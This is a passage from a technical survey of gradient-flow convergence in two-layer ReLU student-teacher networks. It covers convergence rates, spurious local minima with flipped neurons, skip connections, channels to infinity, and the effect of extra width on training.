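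The conditions on U depend on the unknown optimum. Akiyama and Suzuki (2021), in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, verified them for ReLU students when the target neurons are orthogonal, their output weights are positive and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. With a number of samples polynomial in m₀ and d, and a small enough λ, the penalized loss has a unique optimum with exactly m₀ directions. The squared errors in the strengths and in the directions, each summed over the neurons, are of order m₀λ². The penalty therefore selects a student close to the target, although many other students fit the same samples and differ from the target only in wedges that contain no samples. Gradually lowering λ recovers the target exactly.

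They also proved that a modified gradient descent reaches this optimum, exploring slowly at first and then converging at a linear rate. Each neuron's step size is α|a||w|/(a²+|w|²), which prevents output weights from changing sign, so half of them start positive and half negative. The ReLU kink causes no problems near the optimum because, with finitely many samples, almost surely none lies exactly on it.

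The exploration phase requires a width of order e^(1/α²)/α, with α below λ²/8 if the penalized loss stays below 1. For λ = 0.1, the exponential factor alone exceeds 10²⁷⁷⁰⁰⁰. In an experiment with five target neurons, five inputs and 100 samples, Akiyama and Suzuki found that a student with 100 neurons reached the optimum, while one with five neurons did not.

### Targets spread over a continuum

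A target can itself be a distribution ν over infinitely many neurons. If the output weights are fixed at one, the population loss becomes

½∬ K(w, w′) d(μ−ν)(w) d(μ−ν)(w′), with K(w, w′) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w′·x)].

Statisticians call this a kernel mean discrepancy. It is convex when distributions of neurons are mixed but usually not along the paths by which neurons move, so the standard convergence proofs do not apply.

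Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, proved local convergence rates, starting with a model in which the neurons lie on a torus. The loss in this model is a weighted sum over the Fourier modes of μ − ν. The mode with frequency k has weight (2π|k|)^(−2s), so high frequencies contribute less to the loss when s is larger.

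For s = 1 the loss falls exponentially from any bounded initial density if both densities are bounded below by a positive constant. For s > 1, the theorem assumes that

- both densities are at least some α > 0;
- the initial density has γ square-integrable derivatives, with γ more than half the torus's dimension, and the target has γ + s;
- the initial loss is below a threshold that depends on these quantities.

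The loss then falls at least as fast as t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)).

When the target is uniform and μ is close to it, Fourier mode k of their difference decays as exp(−(2π|k|)^(2−2s)·t). For s = 1, every mode has rate 1. For s = 2 in one dimension, mode 1 has rate 0.025 and mode 10 has rate 0.00025. For any s > 1, the rates tend to zero as the frequency grows, so no single exponential rate holds for all modes. At time t, the modes with 2π|k| above t^(1/(2s−2)) have hardly changed. The smoothness of the initial density limits their contribution to the loss to order t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)), and some initial densities attain this order.

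The curvature here is positive in every direction, unlike near split neurons, but it has no positive lower bound across the infinitely many directions. The Łojasiewicz exponent near the target is ½ + (s−1)/(2(γ+s)). For s = 2 and γ = 1 this is 2/3, the same exponent as for a loss that grows as the cube of the distance from its minimum. The Łojasiewicz inequality holds only while the density stays positive and smooth, and most of the proof shows that the density keeps these properties if the flow starts close enough to the target.

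Chizat and colleagues apply the same argument to ReLU students with both layers trained and inputs uniform on the unit sphere. If the number of inputs d is even and γ ≥ d/2 is an integer, a flow that starts close to the target satisfies

loss = O(t^(−1−2(γ+1)/d)).

The initial density must have γ square-integrable derivatives, and the target density must have γ + 1. Both must be positive and take equal values at opposite directions. With the least smoothness allowed, the rate is t⁻³ for two inputs and t^(−2.02) for 100, and smoother densities give faster decay.

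These assumptions restrict the target to a smooth even function plus a large enough constant. They exclude every target with finitely many neurons, because finitely many neurons have no density. The theorem also requires nonnegative strengths. If strengths can have either sign, many pairs of positive and negative densities represent the same target, and the convergence rate is an open problem.

In simulations with two inputs and 800 neurons each in the student and target, the loss fell slightly faster than the theorem guarantees, and the runs converged without starting close to the target. The closeness assumption may still be necessary in general, since finite ReLU students can have strict local minima.

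### What finite width changes

A wide enough student stays close to the infinite-width flow over any fixed period, but the width needed may grow with the length of the period. Petit and colleagues proved that if the limiting flow converges and every non-optimal distribution has an escape region, then for any ε > 0, all sufficiently wide students end within ε of the lowest possible loss. The theorem does not give a sufficient width.

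The main difficulty is that finitely many neurons cannot cover the parameter space, so a student may have no neurons in the escape region it needs. If a region holds a share p of the initial distribution, m random neurons all miss it with probability (1−p)ᵐ. For p = 1%, this is 37% with 100 neurons and 0.004% with 1,000. In high dimension p can be tiny. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in 10¹⁵ random directions lie within 45 degrees of a given one. This calculation may be too pessimistic because neurons can move into a region during training. The successful students in these experiments were also far narrower than the calculation would suggest is necessary.

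Finite width also changes the end of the descent, because a finite student has only finitely many curved directions and the ever-slower modes of the continuum stop at some frequency. On the one-dimensional torus with s = 2, 800 neurons resolve frequencies up to about 400, where the rate is 1.6×10⁻⁷. If the target also has 800 neurons, the loss should therefore change from power-law to exponential decay after a time of several million. If the target is a continuum, the student generally cannot represent it, and the loss levels off above zero.

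For a finite target without a penalty, the infinite-width rate is still unsettled. Xu and Du's t⁻³ theorem holds at every finite width above one, but its constants depend on the width m, so the result does not automatically extend to infinite width.

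## When gradient flow fails to reach a zero-loss solution

Most of the rates above apply once the flow is close to a zero-loss solution. A flow that starts from random weights may never get there. It can settle at a local minimum with positive loss, or follow a valley along which some weights grow without limit while the loss hardly falls. How often the flow fails depends on the student's width, the arrangement of the target's neurons and the starting weights.

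### Local minima with flipped neurons

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Safran and Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that a ReLU student can have local minima with positive loss even when it is as wide as its target and the target's neurons are orthogonal. They also found that extra neurons make a zero-loss solution easier to reach. Arjevani and Field then found that these minima are often symmetric, in that swapping two target neurons together with their matching student neurons leaves the weights unchanged. By 2021 they had used this symmetry to compute the Hessian eigenvalues of families of minima.

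*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes what distinguishes the families and how often gradient flow ends in each. The student network has ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at one, the inputs are Gaussian, and the target neurons are orthogonal and of equal length. The population loss then depends on the weights only through the inner products among student neurons and between student and target neurons. These inner products obey a closed set of differential equations, a mean-field description that needs no samples and doesn't involve the input dimension.

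In each family, a certain number of student neurons point roughly opposite to a target neuron. The identity

max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z

helps explain why the flow doesn't turn them around. A neuron with input weights −w̄ reproduces the even half of the target neuron, ½|w̄·x|, but has the wrong sign in the linear half. Its error is the linear function −w̄·x, which alone would cost a loss of ½. Every other ReLU neuron also has a linear half, so the others can supply the missing function by leaning slightly towards w̄. With 17 neurons, if each of the other 16 adds 2/17 of w̄ to its input weights, the loss drops to about 0.03. When all the neurons adjust, it drops to about 0.0125. By then little error remains to push the flipped neuron back, and any turn would worsen its fit to the even half.

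With 17 student neurons, 17 target neurons and 784 inputs, the final losses clustered near 0.0125, 0.024, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.054 for one to five flipped neurons. Huang and colleagues also calculated these loss values from equations. If all flipped neurons play the same role, and so do all the others, only 11 different inner products remain, and setting their rates of change to zero gives 11 equations. They solved these numerically, starting from the end points of simulated runs, and the losses at the solutions match the clusters in the simulations.

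Flipped neurons also appeared with leaky ReLU, but not with the error function. This fits the explanation above, since the error function is odd and has no even part for a flipped neuron to reproduce. Other kinds of local minima still occurred with the error function.

### Success rates and width

For each width, the table gives the share of 10,000 random starts that succeeded. A run counts as a success once its loss falls below 10⁻³, according to *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology that covers the same simulations in more detail.

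| Target neurons | No surplus neuron | One surplus neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 66.4% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 45.1% | 91.4% |
| 15 | 21.8% | 75.4% |
| 17 | 13.2% | 57.5% |
| 19 | 7.4% | 44.2% |

For 20 target neurons and no surplus student neurons, the rate is 5.2%. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained students with 20, 21 and 22 neurons on a 20-neuron target, using 1,000 starts for each width. Many loss curves levelled off in the same kind of bands, but more reached zero loss as the student became wider.

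Another set of runs with 17 target neurons shows which families the surplus neurons remove. The columns do not add up to 100% because some runs ended with more flipped neurons or had not settled.

| Flipped neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero loss) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
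| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The figure for 19 student neurons is uncertain. In a comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report 77.5% for the same setting, and 99.5% when the output weights are trained too.

One surplus neuron eliminates the local minima in which a single neuron is flipped. Huang and colleagues took local minima of students without surplus neurons, added an idle neuron and moved all the weights by small random amounts. The flow then moved away from the minimum, whereas it returned when no neuron had been added. This agrees with an earlier theorem of Safran and colleagues that splitting a neuron at such a minimum creates a direction in which the loss curves downward.

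Minima with two or more flipped neurons can still exist after a neuron is added. They are new arrangements in which the extra neuron contributes to the output, rather than minima of the smaller network with an idle neuron attached. Tests that only split neurons or add idle ones therefore miss them.

Huang also looked for low-loss paths between copies of a minimum that differ only in the order of the neurons. Without surplus neurons, every path crossed a clear barrier. With one surplus neuron, several paths fell to zero loss between their end points, which suggests that the remaining minima have narrow basins. The method is numerically delicate, and Huang treats the result as exploratory.

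Surplus student neurons help only if they can shrink or if several can combine to match one target neuron. When Huang and colleagues fixed every student neuron's length to that of the target neurons, 19 student neurons could not reproduce 17 target neurons, and the loss never fell below about 0.355.

### Adding a linear term

If flipped neurons raise the loss because of the missing linear function, they should not raise it when the student can compute any linear function separately. A trainable term b·x, called a linear skip connection because it passes the input around the neurons, lets the student do this. The student can then reproduce the target with any subset of its neurons flipped by adding the corresponding vectors w̄ to b. With 17 target neurons, all 2¹⁷ = 131,072 choices of sign are exact solutions.

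*Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies the population loss of ReLU networks without biases on Gaussian inputs. The target's output weights are positive, and its input weights all lie in one plane. The paper proves that if the student is at least as wide as the target and has a linear skip connection, every local minimum with nonnegative output weights has zero loss. Generative AI did much of the proof search, and the proof checker Lean verified the results.

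The proof uses the same identity. Even and odd functions of a Gaussian input are uncorrelated, so the loss without a skip splits into two parts:

loss = (loss of the even halves) + ⅛|Σₖ aₖwₖ − Σⱼ āⱼw̄ⱼ|².

A skip connection removes the second part, because the best b always cancels it. This leaves the loss for neurons with activation ½|z|, for which Zhou and colleagues proved convergence when the initial loss is low. Zimmermann and colleagues drop that requirement, but only for planar targets. Their result does not cover the orthogonal targets in the simulations above, with 17 neurons in 17 different directions.

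Without the skip connection, width alone may not be enough for gradient flow to reach zero loss. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a target with three neurons and two inputs for which students of every width from three up have a local minimum with positive loss. A wide, randomly initialized student need not end at that minimum, so the result is consistent with the infinite-width theorem of Chizat and Bach, which concerns flows whose neurons start out spread over all directions.

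With two inputs and positive output weights, the student's neurons at any point of zero gradient have at most twice as many distinct directions as the target has neurons, however wide the student is. A student with 1,000 neurons that is stuck on the three-neuron target therefore has at most six directions. At every local minimum with nonnegative output weights, the input weights of each active student neuron also lie in the span of the target's input weights, with or without a skip connection.

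### Channels to infinity

Splitting a neuron of a narrower network can create segments of local minima, and some gradient flows end on them. Martinelli and colleagues trained student networks with one to five neurons on a function of two inputs that none of them could fit exactly. Between 10% and 30% of the runs ended on such a segment when the networks had no biases, and almost none did when they had biases.

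The lines of zero gradient created by splitting still matter, because long channels run parallel to them. These are the paths on which two neurons' input weights merge while their output weights diverge with opposite signs. To see what such a pair computes, write the input weights as w + εe and w − εe, where e has length one, and let c = a₁ + a₂ and s = ε(a₁ − a₂). Expanding in ε gives

a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) = cσ(w·x) + s(e·x)σ′(w·x) + terms of order ε².

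As ε shrinks with c and s fixed, the pair's output approaches that of a neuron plus the derivative of a neuron with respect to its input weights. For example, c = 0, s = 1 and ε = 0.01 give output weights of 50 and −50 on two neurons whose input weights differ by only 0.02.

For softplus, σ′ is the sigmoid, so the second term is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that rises from 0 to 1 across a plane.

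In a small example, the lowest possible loss lies at the end of a channel. Martinelli and colleagues fitted a four-parameter student, with two error-function neurons and no biases, to a sum of two steps, one on each side of zero. The student's best fit needs the derivative term, which it can only approach as its parameters go to infinity.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from standard random weights to see how common channels are. They varied the numbers of inputs, neurons and layers, and used as targets a curved test function and random functions of different roughness. A run counted as ending in a channel if

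- its weights exceeded a norm of 1,000;
- two input weight vectors were almost parallel;
- more than 90% of the late weight changes stayed within the directions of the channel.

They report a substantial probability of reaching channels for every kind of target, and a higher one for rougher targets. Final losses in channels were about as low as at ordinary local minima. The students could not represent most of these targets exactly, so the frequencies do not directly apply to students that have an exact solution.

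A run in a channel is easy to mistake for one at a flat minimum, because the loss curve looks level and the Hessian has an eigenvalue close to zero along the channel. Across the channel, however, the curvature grows as 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η can't advance past the point where this curvature reaches 2/η, which happens when ε is of order √η. The weights then stop at large but finite values, and the loss curve doesn't show that the loss is lower further along the channel.

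A smaller step size helps very little. Making the output weights ten times larger requires an η 100 times smaller and a flow time 10,000 times longer, so the number of steps grows a million-fold. Weight decay also stops the run, once the penalty for larger weights outweighs the remaining decrease in the loss. The practical way to detect a channel is to look for two neurons with nearly parallel input weights and large output weights of opposite sign.

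### How the target's neurons are arranged

Targets of the same width can differ greatly in difficulty. Sandbrink and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a target:

- **Maximally dissimilar:** the input weights point in directions as different as possible without being exact opposites. Half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1.
- **Standard:** the input weights are random Gaussian vectors, the biases are zero and the output weights have random signs.
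- **Minimally dissimilar:** all input weights lie within a cone of angle π/8 (22.5 degrees) and all output weights are +1. The biases are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

The target's width and the input dimension ranged from 2 to 16. In almost all settings, students succeeded most often on the maximally dissimilar targets and least often on the minimally dissimilar ones. Softplus and tanh networks gave similar results to ReLU networks, so flipped neurons can't be the whole explanation.

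Gradient flow can fail partly because there are only finitely many samples. A ReLU neuron with a bias has its kink on a plane in input space, and if the kink moves past all the samples, the neuron is either inactive on all of them or linear on all of them. An inactive neuron has zero gradient, so it stays inactive. A linear neuron can also get stuck if its output weight has the wrong sign for the remaining error.

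Sandbrink and colleagues show how gradient flow can fail to reach zero loss with one student neuron and one target neuron. With unlimited Gaussian inputs and an output weight always kept at its best value, every flow reaches the target. But if the student neuron starts at a large angle to the target neuron, its kink travels far from the origin before coming back. With finitely many samples, the kink can pass all of them on the way out and stay there. In simulations of ordinary gradient flow, neurons that started at large angles often failed in this way, and no neuron that started with the wrong output sign matched its target.

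In the same idealized analysis with two neurons and no biases, there are no bad local minima when the two target neurons have the same output sign. When their signs differ, there are local minima at which both student neurons align with the same target neuron, and fewer starts lead to these minima as the angle between the target neurons grows. In larger networks trained on finite data, the minimally dissimilar targets were the hardest, although this analysis suggests they should be easy because all their output weights are positive. They were the hardest because more neurons drifted beyond the samples. On the maximally dissimilar targets, failed students more often had all their kinks among the samples.

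The analysis also suggests that training would succeed more often if the output weights adapted before the kinks moved far. Raising the learning rate of the output weights or lowering that of the biases substantially improved the success rates for all three kinds of target.

### Why wider students train faster before they train slower

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* gives two reasons why surplus neurons should make training easier. The first concerns the chance of starting near a solution. Let P(m) be the probability that a student of width m, with initial weights of order 1/√m, starts within ε of a global minimum. For one input and one output, the paper derives

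P(m+1)/P(m) ≥ 0.156·A·(m+1)²·((m+1)/m)ᵐ·(ε/C)^(1/4),

where A is the sum of the absolute output weights of the target, and C bounds the loss's fourth-order growth along a direction created by splitting. For A = 1 and ε/C = 10⁻⁸, the right side exceeds 1 from width 15 onwards, so each further neuron raises the probability. For ε/C = 10⁻¹⁶ this takes a width of about 150. The bound compares neighbouring widths, so the probability itself can still be tiny.

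The exponent ¼ comes from the quartic growth of the loss around split neurons. Where the loss grows as Cδ⁴, it stays below ε up to a distance δ = (ε/C)^(1/4), which is 0.01 for ε/C = 10⁻⁸. With quadratic growth and the same constant, the distance would be 0.0001. The flatness that slows the end of the descent therefore also enlarges the region around the solution where the loss is below ε.

The second reason is that surplus neurons can make the curvatures in the curved directions more equal. This helps gradient descent because the largest curvature limits the step size and the smallest sets the speed. Suppose a neuron is split evenly into q copies, each with the original input weights and 1/q of the output weight. Moving one copy's input weights then changes the network's output by 1/q as much as before, and adding up the squares over q copies divides the curvature for the input weights by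 q. The curvature for the output weight is multiplied by q. If the input weights contribute 9 to the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues and the output weight contributes 1, splitting the neuron into three changes the total from 10 to 3 + 3 = 6. When the output weight already has the larger curvature, splitting makes the imbalance worse.

This argument shows that better-conditioned solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In the paper's experiments, training usually did find them. Student networks with 8 to 64 neurons learned targets with eight neurons, using either ReLU or sigmoid activation. As the width increased, the largest eigenvalue, the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue) and the number of steps to convergence all fell. Deeper networks showed the same trends.

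These results seem to contradict the proofs that surplus neurons slow convergence, but they concern different parts of training.

| Work | Loss range | Training | Effect of surplus neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | From a random start to 10⁻³ | Gradient flow on the population loss | More runs succeed |
| *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* | From a random start to 5×10⁻⁵ | Stochastic gradient descent and Adam, with new samples at each step | Fewer steps |
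| Xu and Du | Towards zero, in the limit of long times | Gradient descent on the population loss | The loss falls as t⁻³ instead of exponentially |

The condition number in the experiments also leaves out the directions that cause the slow phase, because it uses only positive eigenvalues and those directions have eigenvalue zero at a split solution. A student can therefore have a better condition number than a narrower student and still converge more slowly in the end.

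In the cubic valley for two ReLU neurons and one target neuron, the loss is about π²/(6t³), which reaches 5×10⁻⁵ at t ≈ 32. A single neuron whose loss falls as ¼e^(−t) reaches the same value at t ≈ 8.5. The loss reaches 10⁻¹² at t ≈ 11,800 in the valley and at t ≈ 26 for the single neuron. A run that stops at 5×10⁻⁵ therefore shows little of the power law, and from small initial weights it may show none.

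Using Adam may widen the difference. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so small gradients slow it less than they slow gradient flow. Xu and Du's theorem does not cover Adam.

Which width is faster overall therefore depends on the precision required. On a 17-neuron target, a student without surplus neurons succeeds in about one run out of eight, so it needs about eight attempts on average. If the timings for the small ReLU example carry over, surplus neurons slow training by a factor of four at 5×10⁻⁵, which takes less time than eight attempts, but by a factor of 450 at 10⁻¹², which takes more. In principle, one can avoid both the repeated attempts and the slowdown by training a student with surplus neurons until its neurons form clear groups around the target neurons, then merging each group into one neuron and continuing to train. For orthogonal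 ReLU targets with output weights of one, the final convergence is then exponential.
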